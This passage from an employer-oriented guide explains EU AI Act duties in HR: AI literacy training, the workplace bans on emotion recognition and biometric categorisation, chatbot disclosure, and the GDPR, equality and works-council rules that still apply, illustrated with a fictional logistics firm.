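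The Commission also runs a repository of more than 40 literacy programmes from companies and public bodies. Employers can draw ideas from these programmes, but copying one does not create a presumption of compliance, according to the Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page. The repository predates the Commission's new obligation to publish practical examples of compliance on its Single Information Platform, a website about the Act. Employers can also send questions through the platform to the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, according to the Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*.

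The AI Board must also adopt recommendations, but it does not appear to have done so as of 5 December 2026. Employers have little reason to wait for them, because they are meant to help the Commission and the member states promote AI literacy.

### A training procedure for HR

The Bundesnetzagentur recommends identifying needs, designing measures, and then recording and reviewing them. For an HR department, this could become five steps:

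1. List everyone who uses AI in HR work, by role. For each role, note the tools, their purpose and the people they affect. Include agency staff, and ask about general chatbots that the company did not buy for HR.
2. Decide what each role needs to know, taking into account what its members know already.
3. Train people on the tools they actually use, with examples from their own work.
4. Record the content, length and date of each session and who attended. Add a short note explaining why each role received that training.
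5. Repeat the relevant part when a tool, its purpose or its users change, and review the whole plan regularly.

Everyone on the list needs the basics: what AI is, which tools the company uses, how those tools can be wrong or biased, what data people must not enter, and whom to tell about a problem. Free courses can cover much of this. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), for example, offers introductions to AI and to the Act. A general course cannot explain the employer's own tools, so staff also need training specific to their roles.

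**Recruiters** should know what a ranking score measures and which information the tool does not use. They should practise reading applications before seeing the score, and learn to check low rankings for errors. They also need to know when to stop using the tool, for instance if it keeps placing applicants with career breaks at the bottom.

**Line managers** need to understand what can affect a performance rating. A worker may be rated slow because a scanner broke or because she was training a new colleague. Managers should learn to look for such explanations before they act on a rating, and to record why they followed or rejected it.

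**HR analysts** need more technical training. They should be able to compare results across groups, recognise when a group is too small to support a conclusion, and notice when a tool's results shift after an update. They should also know how apparently neutral data, such as a postcode, can stand in for ethnic origin.

Interface recommends the deepest training for people who operate, oversee or buy high-risk tools, including those used for recruitment screening. An employer may want to train these people first, because from December 2027 those who oversee such tools will need specialised knowledge of them, as Cabral (2025) explains.

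### An illustrative training plan

Suppose Kestrel Logistics identifies 56 people who need training. They are 12 recruiters (two from an agency), 40 line managers, three HR analysts and the buyer who chooses HR software. The buyer may fall outside Article 4 because she does not use the tools, but Kestrel includes her so that she can question suppliers. The training hours below are invented because the Act sets no minimum.

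| Role | People | Basic training, hours each | Training on own tools, hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 12 | 1 | 3 | 48 |
| Line managers | 40 | 1 | 2 | 120 |
| HR analysts and buyer | 4 | 1 | 7 | 32 |
| **Total** | **56** | | | **200** |

HR and IT staff spend another 50 hours preparing the sessions, which brings the total to 250 hours. If an hour of work costs Kestrel €40 on average, the first year costs €10,000, or about €180 for each person trained.

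In the second year, Kestrel gives everyone a one-hour refresher, which takes 56 staff hours in total. The supplier updates the CV ranker to score recorded interviews as well as written applications, so Kestrel gives the twelve recruiters an extra hour on the new function before they use it. The year's 68 hours cost €2,720, not counting preparation and any training for new staff.

Kestrel's warehouse workers also use the policy chatbot to ask about their own leave. They arguably use it for themselves, not on Kestrel's behalf, so Article 4 may not cover them. Kestrel still puts a notice above the chat window saying that answers can be wrong and that HR will confirm any decision about leave.

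A very small employer can do much less. Clemens suggests that a freelancer needs only a one-page note on the tools, their risks and the precautions taken, plus a short training record. A shop with eight employees that uses a chatbot only to draft job advertisements might add a half-hour talk, but it would need to do more if it also used the chatbot to choose whom to interview.

### What weak compliance looks like

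Suppose Kestrel instead sends all 56 people a 20-minute video called "What is AI?" and files a list of who watched it. Kestrel has taken a measure, but the new Article 4 still requires it to take into account people's different roles and knowledge, the tools they use, and the applicants and workers those tools affect. The video isn't adapted to any of these, so an authority could find a breach without testing what anyone learned, although Kestrel could argue that taking a measure is enough.

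Other warning signs are easy to spot:

- The employer only forwards the supplier's manual.
- Agency recruiters use the ranking tool but receive no briefing.
- The last training took place before a major update to the tool.
- The record shows who attended but not what they learned about.
- The course teaches people to work faster with AI but not to notice its mistakes.

Interface finds that corporate training often puts productivity and tool use first. It also points out that completion records show only that training took place. An employer would learn more from a simple exercise. Kestrel could give its recruiters ten invented applications, with two strong candidates placed at the bottom of the ranking, and count how many recruiters find them.

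The law does not require an AI literacy test, and a good result would not prove compliance. Interface advises against introducing AI literacy certificates yet, partly because researchers designed the existing validated tests for students and the general population. Employers should therefore be wary of any supplier that sells a certificate as proof of compliance with Article 4.

### How a breach could be punished

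Article 99, the Act's main penalty provision, does not specify a fine for breaching Article 4, as MuchSkills notes. An employer could still face consequences in several ways.

National law is the most direct route to enforcing Article 4. The European Commission believes market surveillance authorities can penalise breaches under the penalty laws that each member state must adopt, so the risk varies by country. Penalties must be proportionate, and the Commission considers them more likely if poor training has led to an incident. If a country's law has no specific penalty for Article 4, an employer could argue that the authority has no clear basis for a fine, but the employer might still face a warning or an order to improve. Kestrel would need to check the law in Belgium and Poland.

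Poor training could also increase the penalty for another breach. Article 99 lists aggravating and mitigating factors for authorities to consider when they set fines. If an untrained manager used a banned AI practice, the authority could treat the lack of training as evidence of negligence.

Finally, someone who suffers harm may sue under national law, although the Act itself creates no right to compensation. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it causes harm. Suppose Kestrel's CV ranker marks down an applicant for an employment gap, and a recruiter rejects her without knowing the tool does this. Her lawyer could use the recruiter's lack of training as evidence of carelessness. The Bundesnetzagentur therefore recommends keeping good records, which would let Kestrel show what it had taught the recruiter and when.

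## Banned practices and disclosure duties that already apply in hiring and at work

Some HR tools are already illegal in the EU. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or uses biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. Article 50 requires AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI. Both articles already apply, and the EU left the workplace bans unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

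### Inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI to infer a person's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban binds employers as well as suppliers because it covers use. The main guidance, the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), interprets "workplace" to include virtual workplaces and every stage from recruitment to dismissal.

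The lawmakers doubted that the technology works, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They were also concerned that workers have little power to refuse it. Bird & Bird's *AI & the Workplace*, a law firm's guide, gives typical examples of banned uses:

- analysing employees' faces in meetings to assess their engagement
- tracking call-centre workers' emotions through webcams and voice recognition
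- using emotion recognition on applicants or people on probation.

The ban covers only inferring emotions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of typing. A tool that rates an applicant's enthusiasm from the text of a cover letter is therefore not banned, though it would normally be high-risk. Software may also detect a smile or a raised voice if it draws no conclusion about how the person feels. Wolters Kluwer warns that suppliers could exploit this by presenting an emotion tool as a simple smile detector.

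Lawyers can also dispute what counts as biometric. The GDPR uses the term only for data that can uniquely identify someone. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission applies the broader definition to the ban. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that a recital of the Act says to interpret the term in light of the GDPR. A supplier could therefore argue that the ban does not cover a voice tool that cannot identify the speaker. An employer that relied on this argument could still break data protection law. The Hungarian data protection authority did not classify Budapest Bank's voice recordings as biometric data, but in 2022 it still ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in them.

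The Future of Privacy Forum identifies two more uncertainties. The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, so it may not cover a system that predicts from employees' faces who is about to resign. The Dutch data protection authority believes the ban does cover such a system. The second uncertainty is whether the ban covers a tool whose main purpose is lawful, such as transcribing meetings, but which can also infer emotions. An employer can avoid that question by having the supplier disable emotion inference.

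The ban on emotion recognition at work does not protect customers. A call centre may analyse callers' emotions, subject to other rules, but it must make sure the system does not analyse its staff, whose voices are on the same recordings. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines also allow emotion recognition purely for an employee's personal training, as long as the results do not reach HR or affect how the employer assesses that person.

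### The medical and safety exceptions

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that therapeutic tools should be certified medical devices and that "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. The employer must have an explicit need for the tool and may not use the tool's data for anything else.

The exception to the ban does not cover general wellbeing. A tool for detecting burnout or depression at work remains banned, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). The same goes for general stress monitoring, so an employer could not use an app that measures office workers' stress from their voices, even in a wellness programme. Wolters Kluwer thinks the safety exception might cover stress monitoring in sectors such as construction and transport, where a lapse can cause a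 fatal accident.

Fatigue and pain are physical states, not emotions, so Kestrel Logistics could install a camera that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep, but it could not use the camera to report drivers who look bored or irritated. Wolters Kluwer adds that employers should check whether a less intrusive measure would work, which for Kestrel might mean longer breaks.

### Sorting people by biometric data

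Article 5(1)(g) bans AI that categorises individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. An interview tool that guesses candidates' ethnic origin from their faces would break this rule, even if the employer wanted the information to improve diversity. The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric data, so a supplier can check whether its test images include enough people from each group.

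Age, gender and disability are not on the list. The ban also does not cover guessing someone's ethnic origin from their name, because a name is not biometric data. Guessing any of these traits could still lead to unlawful discrimination.

### Who must disclose that a chatbot is AI

Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. If an employer buys a recruitment chatbot or an AI interviewer, this duty normally falls on the supplier. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an employer takes on the duty if it develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name. The same applies if it modifies a bought system, for example with new training data, and then runs it under its own name.

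The rules are less clear for an employer that only adds its name and logo to a supplier's chatbot. Data Protection Report treats such an employer as a provider, but the Act's definition also requires the provider to have developed the system or had it developed. The employer can avoid the dispute by checking that the chatbot is clearly identified to users as AI. The grace period covered only machine-readable marking, so chatbots already in use had no extra time to comply.

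The duty depends on who communicates with the candidate. If a recruiter properly reviews and sends an AI-drafted email, the candidate is dealing with the recruiter. If an AI agent writes to the candidate itself, it must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it acts, even if a recruiter could step in. Kestrel's interview scheduler, which only matches calendars and sends reminders, probably falls outside the rule. A version that negotiated interview times by email would be covered.

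Providers need not tell people that they are interacting with AI when this is obvious, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. One of its examples is an internal HR assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. Kestrel's policy chatbot might qualify if only its trained recruiters used it, but warehouse workers without AI training use it too. A recruitment chatbot open to the public should always tell users that it is AI.

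### What the disclosure must look like

People must receive the information by the start of their first interaction, in a clear and accessible form. One prominent message is usually enough, such as a chatbot's opening line or a spoken statement at the start of a call. The Commission considers the following insufficient on their own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- the word "assistant"
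- a general statement that the website uses AI
- a distinctive sound.

The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused. Some situations call for reminders, such as when the system deals with vulnerable people. The Commission does not list job interviews among these situations, but it suggests reminders in longer voice conversations, especially after an interruption.

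### Article 50 does not cover assessment by AI

Article 50(1) requires that candidates be told when they are talking to an AI system. Article 26(11) separately requires employers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but this duty does not apply until 2 December 2027.

Kestrel's CV ranker scores applications in the background and never communicates with applicants, so Article 50(1) does not apply to it. Any HR guide that cites Article 50 as the reason employers must disclose such scoring is wrong about both the article and the date. The Commission treats the two duties as complementary and allows employers to combine them in one notice. Data protection law may already require employers to tell applicants about the scoring.

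### The EURES notice to jobseekers

EURES, the EU's network of employment services, published *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* on 27 August 2026, a month after the postponement took effect. The table compares the publication's main claims with the law on that date.

| Claim in the notice | Assessment | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| AI in employment decisions is high-risk | Broadly right | Some tools qualify for an exception |
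| AI cannot make the final hiring decision without a qualified human | Misleading | The AI Act's human oversight duties start in December 2027; the GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions |
| Inferring emotions, stress or personality traits and scoring people on them is banned | Too broad | The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, and in the Commission's view stress, but has exceptions; it does not mention personality traits |
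| Companies must check for bias, keep technical records and ensure human oversight from 2 August 2026 | Wrong | These high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, and some bind only providers |
| The rules bind companies that use AI as well as those that provide it | Right | The two groups have different duties |
| The rules can apply to companies outside the EU | Right | They apply if, for example, the system's output is used in the EU |
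| Candidates have a right to know beforehand that AI is used and what role it plays in the decision | Premature under the AI Act | Article 26(11) starts in December 2027; data protection law may require some of this information now |
| Candidates can ask for a human to review the decision | Too broad | This right comes from the GDPR and covers certain fully automated decisions |
| AI may not analyse candidates' expressions, tone of voice or body language | Too broad | The ban covers inferring emotions, not every analysis of a face or voice |
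| Candidates can find out what data a company holds and often have it deleted | Broadly right | These rights come from the GDPR |

The wrong start date is the most serious error, because it could lead a jobseeker to accuse an employer of breaking rules that do not yet apply. The claim about personality traits could also mislead employers, because Article 5(1)(f) does not ban a test that scores personality from written answers, though such a test is likely to be high-risk.

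The notice lists the European Labour Authority and the Commission's employment department as its authors, but its disclaimer says that EURES articles are meant to inform and stimulate debate and do not necessarily reflect the views of the Authority or the Commission. Employers therefore cannot rely on it as official legal guidance.

EURES also describes a jobseeker in Vienna who felt "dehumanised" by an AI interviewer. The system interrupted, mistook pauses for the end of an answer and made errors in the transcript. None of this breaches Article 5 or Article 50 by itself. The high-risk requirements on accuracy and human oversight are more relevant, but they are among the postponed rules.

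### An AI video interview under both articles

*EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a company that wants to make its interviews fairer. Its tool records and transcribes interviews and evaluates candidates' expressions and tone of voice for signs of enthusiasm, confidence, stress or disengagement. Suppose Kestrel buys a similar product in which a lifelike avatar asks the questions. The supplier offers six functions.

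| Function | Does Article 5 allow it? | What must candidates be told under Article 50? |
|---|---|---|
| The avatar asks questions and responds | Yes | That they are talking to AI and, if the avatar counts as a deepfake, that it is artificial |
| Software transcribes the answers | Yes | Nothing |
| AI scores the content of the transcript | Yes, but it is high-risk | Nothing |
| AI rates enthusiasm, confidence and stress from face and voice | No | A notice would not make it lawful |
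| AI infers ethnic origin from the face | No | A notice would not make it lawful |
| AI estimates age from the face | Yes | That the system is categorising them |

Kestrel must have the emotion ratings and the ethnic-origin function switched off. It should ask the supplier to confirm in writing that the analysis no longer runs, because hiding the results from recruiters is not enough if the software still produces them. Neither ban has an exception for candidates' consent. Kestrel should also switch off the age estimate, which serves no purpose in an interview and could support a discrimination claim.

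If the software judges confidence from a candidate's face or voice, the supplier would have a weak case that confidence is a communication skill and not an emotion, because the Commission's guidelines treat attitudes as emotions for this purpose. The supplier could instead use only the transcript to assess how clearly candidates explain their experience. That would avoid the emotion ban, but the tool would still be high-risk.

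The supplier must make the avatar identify itself as AI. Kestrel may have a separate duty under Article 50(4), which requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The Commission's definition can include realistic avatars of people who do not exist, if viewers could mistake them for real people. Kestrel can cover both points by having the avatar say, and the screen display, this message before the first question: "You are talking to an AI system. The person on screen is not real."

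The supplier must also add machine-readable marks to the avatar's synthetic audio and video. The Commission exempts some unrecorded content that people consume immediately, but Kestrel keeps recordings of its interviews. These marks do not replace the message to candidates, who cannot see or hear them.

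## Data protection, equality and labour law that the delay leaves in place

An employer that screens applicants with software in December 2026 must still comply with data protection, equality and labour law. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which the European Union reworded in July, the Act does not affect the GDPR except through Article 4a, on testing for bias, and Article 59, on supervised test environments for new systems.

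### What employers must tell candidates and staff

The GDPR applies to software that processes personal data, whether or not it counts as AI, so it covers even a simple scoring formula in a spreadsheet. An employer that collects data from applicants or staff must tell them why it needs the data, the legal basis for using it, who receives it, how long it is kept and what rights they have. If the employer gets the data from elsewhere, such as a professional network, it must normally inform the person within a month.

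If an employer relies on software alone to make a decision with serious consequences for someone, it must also give that person meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Anyone can ask for this information again later, and for a copy of their data. The employer has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex, and normally cannot charge a fee.

Kestrel Logistics could explain in its privacy notice that a program compares each CV with the vacancy, scores it from 0 to 100 and rejects applications that score below 60. Saying only "We use modern technology in recruitment" would not be enough. If recruiters took every decision themselves, Kestrel would have to give less detail about the program's logic, but it should still tell applicants that it profiles them.

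Employers can rarely rely on applicants ticking a consent box, because consent under the GDPR must be freely given and people who need a job may feel unable to refuse.

### The data protection impact assessment

An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The GDPR expressly requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects. The EU's data protection authorities add nine warning signs in their guidelines, including scoring, systematic monitoring and data about vulnerable people, among whom they count employees. Two signs are usually enough to require an assessment.

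Kestrel's CV ranker, shift planner and performance-scoring tool would all need one. The interview scheduler probably would not. The assessment must contain four things:

- a description of the processing and its purpose
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
- the measures that will reduce those risks.

The employer must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate ask workers or their representatives for their views. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the employer must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. An employer that skips the assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for breaches of people's information rights or of the rules on automated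 decisions.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

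The contract exception is narrow. The data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out irrelevant ones. An employer with 180 applications would find it hard to argue that it needs such software.

A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice weakened the basis for many employers' assumption that Article 22 does not concern them because a recruiter makes the final choice. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had decided. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants would lack protection, because the bank could not explain the score and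 the agency would not have to.

Suppose 180 people apply for a job at Kestrel. The CV ranker gives 39 of them 60 points or more, and the recruiters read only those applications. The score alone determined the outcome for the other 141, even if a recruiter later clicked "reject all". A recruiter who reads one of the 39 applications in full and is free to disagree with the ranking is probably making a real decision.

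The Court did not define how strongly someone must rely on a score. An employer could also argue that its situation differs from the case because SCHUFA was a separate company, while an employer usually controls its own hiring software. The gap in legal protection that worried the Court may then not exist. That argument would not help Kestrel with the 141 applicants, because its own process rejected them without anyone reading their applications.

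Courts have also examined companies' claims that people review automated decisions about workers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

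### What explanation the employer owes

The Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation in February 2025. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment rated her credit too low. The Court held that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the company had used and how, in a form she could understand. Neither a formula nor a technical description of every step would meet that requirement. The Court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

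For a rejected applicant, that could read: "You scored 52. The program deducted 12 points for a three-year gap in your employment. Without the gap you would have scored 64, above our cut-off of 60." An employer can write this only if its supplier provides the necessary information.

A company that wants to withhold details as trade secrets must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National law cannot give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure.

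### The separate proposal to amend the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the day it proposed the AI amendments, the European Commission also proposed a second omnibus that would amend the GDPR. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would remove one of the main objections to automatic rejection of job applicants, though employers would still have to offer human review.

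The national governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The Council and Parliament must still agree a final text, so employers should plan around the GDPR's current Article 22.

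*Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still being negotiated, would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their employment rights, but the proposal would let companies refuse requests they consider abusive because the person wants the data for a purpose other than data protection.

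### Using sensitive data to test for bias

An employer that wants to know whether its CV ranker disadvantages an ethnic minority needs to know which applicants belong to that minority. The GDPR generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias.

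The original Act had offered this only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union extended it to deployers because bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system. A deployer can rely on Article 4a whether or not its tool is high-risk, so the postponed classification rules make no difference here. The processing must be strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The employer must also meet six conditions:

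- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art security protects them, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the employer documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The employer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
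- The employer's GDPR records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have sufficed.

Because of the first condition, Kestrel should begin with invented applications. It could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and place of schooling, and compare the scores. If this test answers the question, Kestrel may not use real applicants' ethnic data. If it does not, Kestrel could ask applicants to state their ethnic origin on a separate, voluntary form that recruiters never see.

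The ban on access by other parties may cause problems for the many employers who would want the supplier or an outside auditor to run the test. These employers could argue that a contractor working under their instructions is not another party, since the GDPR treats such contractors differently from third parties. Article 4a does not settle the point, so testing in-house is safer.

Sex and age are not sensitive data in this sense, so an employer can compare results for men and women, or for older and younger applicants, under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

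Because Article 4a creates no duty to test, an employer that never checks its CV ranker for bias does not breach it.

### Equality law and discriminatory tools

EU equality law still gives employers a strong reason to test AI tools for bias. Three directives, from 2000 and 2006, prohibit discrimination in recruitment and at work based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. They cover selection criteria whether a manager or a program applies them. Some of the national laws that implement the directives now refer to software. Portugal's Labour Code, for example, applies its equal treatment rules to decisions based on algorithms.

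A rule that looks neutral is indirect discrimination, and unlawful, if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. For example, a tool that ranks applicants and deducts points for career breaks may disadvantage women, who take such breaks to care for children more often than men do.

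In *Dekker*, a Dutch case from 1990, the Court of Justice held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination in hiring does not depend on fault. An employer therefore cannot defend itself against an applicant's claim by saying that a supplier built the AI tool, although it may be able to recover its loss from the supplier.

In 2020, a court in Bologna found a discriminatory Deliveroo algorithm unlawful. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. Kestrel's shift planner, which uses punctuality, could cause the same problem if it does not distinguish between a worker who overslept and one who was in hospital.

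Applicants rarely know how others fared, so the directives ease their burden of proof. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected an engineer of Russian origin without an interview. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that a national court could take into account the company's refusal to disclose anything.

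Suppose the ranker passed 30 of the 120 men who applied to Kestrel (25%) and 9 of the 60 women (15%). With so few applicants, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in eight. If the same rates held across ten similar vacancies, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap, and Kestrel would have to justify the criteria behind it. EU law sets no fixed threshold for how large a gap must be to require justification.

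Testing carries a risk, because an applicant's lawyer may ask for the results. But an employer that has found and corrected a gap is better placed than one that learns of it in court and has no evidence about how its tool works.

Equality bodies, the national offices that support victims of discrimination, may also get more information. The amended Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that enforce equality law ask the market surveillance authority for documents created under the Act, and the authority can demand them from the provider or employer. Few such documents will exist for hiring tools before December 2027. Until then, these bodies can use whatever powers national law already gives them to question employers directly.

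### Works councils and information rights in five countries

An EU directive from 2002 requires larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. National laws go further, and they differ most in whether representatives can stop a tool or only learn about it.

| Country | Main rules | Who is entitled | What they can do |
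|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Workers' Statute, Article 64.4(d) | Works council | Obtain information |
| Portugal | Labour Code, Articles 106.3(s), 424.1(j) and 466.1(d) | Each affected employee, works council and union representatives | Obtain information |
| Germany | Works Constitution Act, sections 87(1) no. 6 and 95 | Works council | Withhold agreement to monitoring tools and selection guidelines |
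| France | Labour Code, Articles L2312-8, L2312-38 and L1221-8 | Works council; candidates | Works council: be informed and consulted beforehand; candidates: be told about recruitment methods |
| Italy | Legislative Decree 152/1997, Article 1-bis; Workers' Statute, Article 4 | Employees and union representatives | Obtain information; negotiate over monitoring tools |

**Spain** introduced its rule in 2021 together with a reform for delivery riders, but the rule applies to companies in every sector. The works council can learn the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. Employers do not have to hand over source code, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Cuatrecasas' guide to employment law in Spain and Portugal.

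Unusually, **Portugal** also requires employers to inform each affected employee. A Portuguese warehouse worker could therefore ask how shift-planning software works even if her company had no works council. Cuatrecasas adds that collective agreements increasingly contain rules on AI and can go beyond the AI Act.

**Germany** gives works councils the most power. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, and if they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The employer also needs the council's agreement to guidelines for selecting staff, including those drawn up by AI. But in January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see the data and so could not monitor them.

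**France** requires companies to consult their works council before introducing new technology, and a pilot can count as introduction. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools that it had begun piloting before the consultation had finished. French employers must also tell candidates in advance which recruitment methods they use, even if a recruiter makes every decision.

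**Italy** requires employers to inform staff and unions about fully automated systems used in hiring, managing or dismissing people. In June 2023 a court in Palermo found that Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, had infringed union rights by withholding such information. Employers generally also need a union agreement or permission from the labour inspectorate to use a tool that allows remote monitoring of workers.

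An employer with sites in several countries, such as Kestrel, may find it simplest to write one description of each tool that is detailed enough for the strictest country, and then follow each country's procedure.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has stricter rules for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise people's work through an app or website. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Its rules on automated management also protect people who are truly self-employed:

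- Platforms must explain their automated monitoring and decision-making systems, including to people who are applying for work.
- They may not process data on a person's emotional or psychological state, or use data to predict whether someone will join a union.
- A human must take any decision to suspend or terminate an account.
- Workers can ask for a human review of important decisions, and the platform must answer within two weeks.
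- Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives about new systems and major changes.

Some of these rules go well beyond the GDPR. They bar platforms from letting software dismiss someone, even with a human review afterwards, which Article 22 of the GDPR sometimes allows employers to do.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Commission urged them that day to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of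 the directive's requirements. Unions fear that some countries will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026).

Germany is among the countries that are late in transposing the Platform Work Directive. Its government had published no draft by late September and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays. Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for transposing the whistle-blower directive late.

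A fine does not give a remedy to a courier whose account an algorithm has closed. Workers generally cannot sue a private company under a directive that their country has not yet put into law, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. In countries that have missed the deadline, couriers still have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national labour law.

The directive does not cover Kestrel, which employs its own warehouse staff. It could apply if Kestrel launched an app that let customers order deliveries from freelance couriers and used software to allocate the jobs.

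### A possible EU law on algorithmic management

In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that ordinary employees need similar protection. They point out that a system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts, and that the AI Act does not cover management software outside its definition of AI. They cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies and mid-caps said they used AI or algorithmic management.

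The Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that may fill part of this gap. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December 2026. It does not appear to have done so by 5 December. Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to require risk assessments, independent human review and collective bargaining over new systems, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy.

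Even a proposal published this month would probably not bind employers before the AI Act's high-risk rules start. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and member states had until December 2026 to apply it.

### An automatic rejection in November 2026

Suppose Elena, who has ten years' experience in logistics, applies to be a shift supervisor at Kestrel's Belgian warehouse. She submits her CV late on 16 November 2026 and receives a rejection four minutes later. She is one of the 141 applicants whom the ranker scored below 60. It deducted 12 points for the three years she spent at home with her children.

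| Claim | Legal basis | Prospects in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of her data and an explanation of the score | GDPR, Article 15 | Strong |
| A challenge to the automatic rejection | GDPR, Article 22 | Strong |
| Compensation for a data protection breach | GDPR, Article 82 | Uncertain, because she must prove actual harm |
| Compensation for sex discrimination | National equality law | Depends on evidence about other applicants |
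| An explanation under the AI Act | AI Act, Article 86 | Weak before 2 December 2027 |

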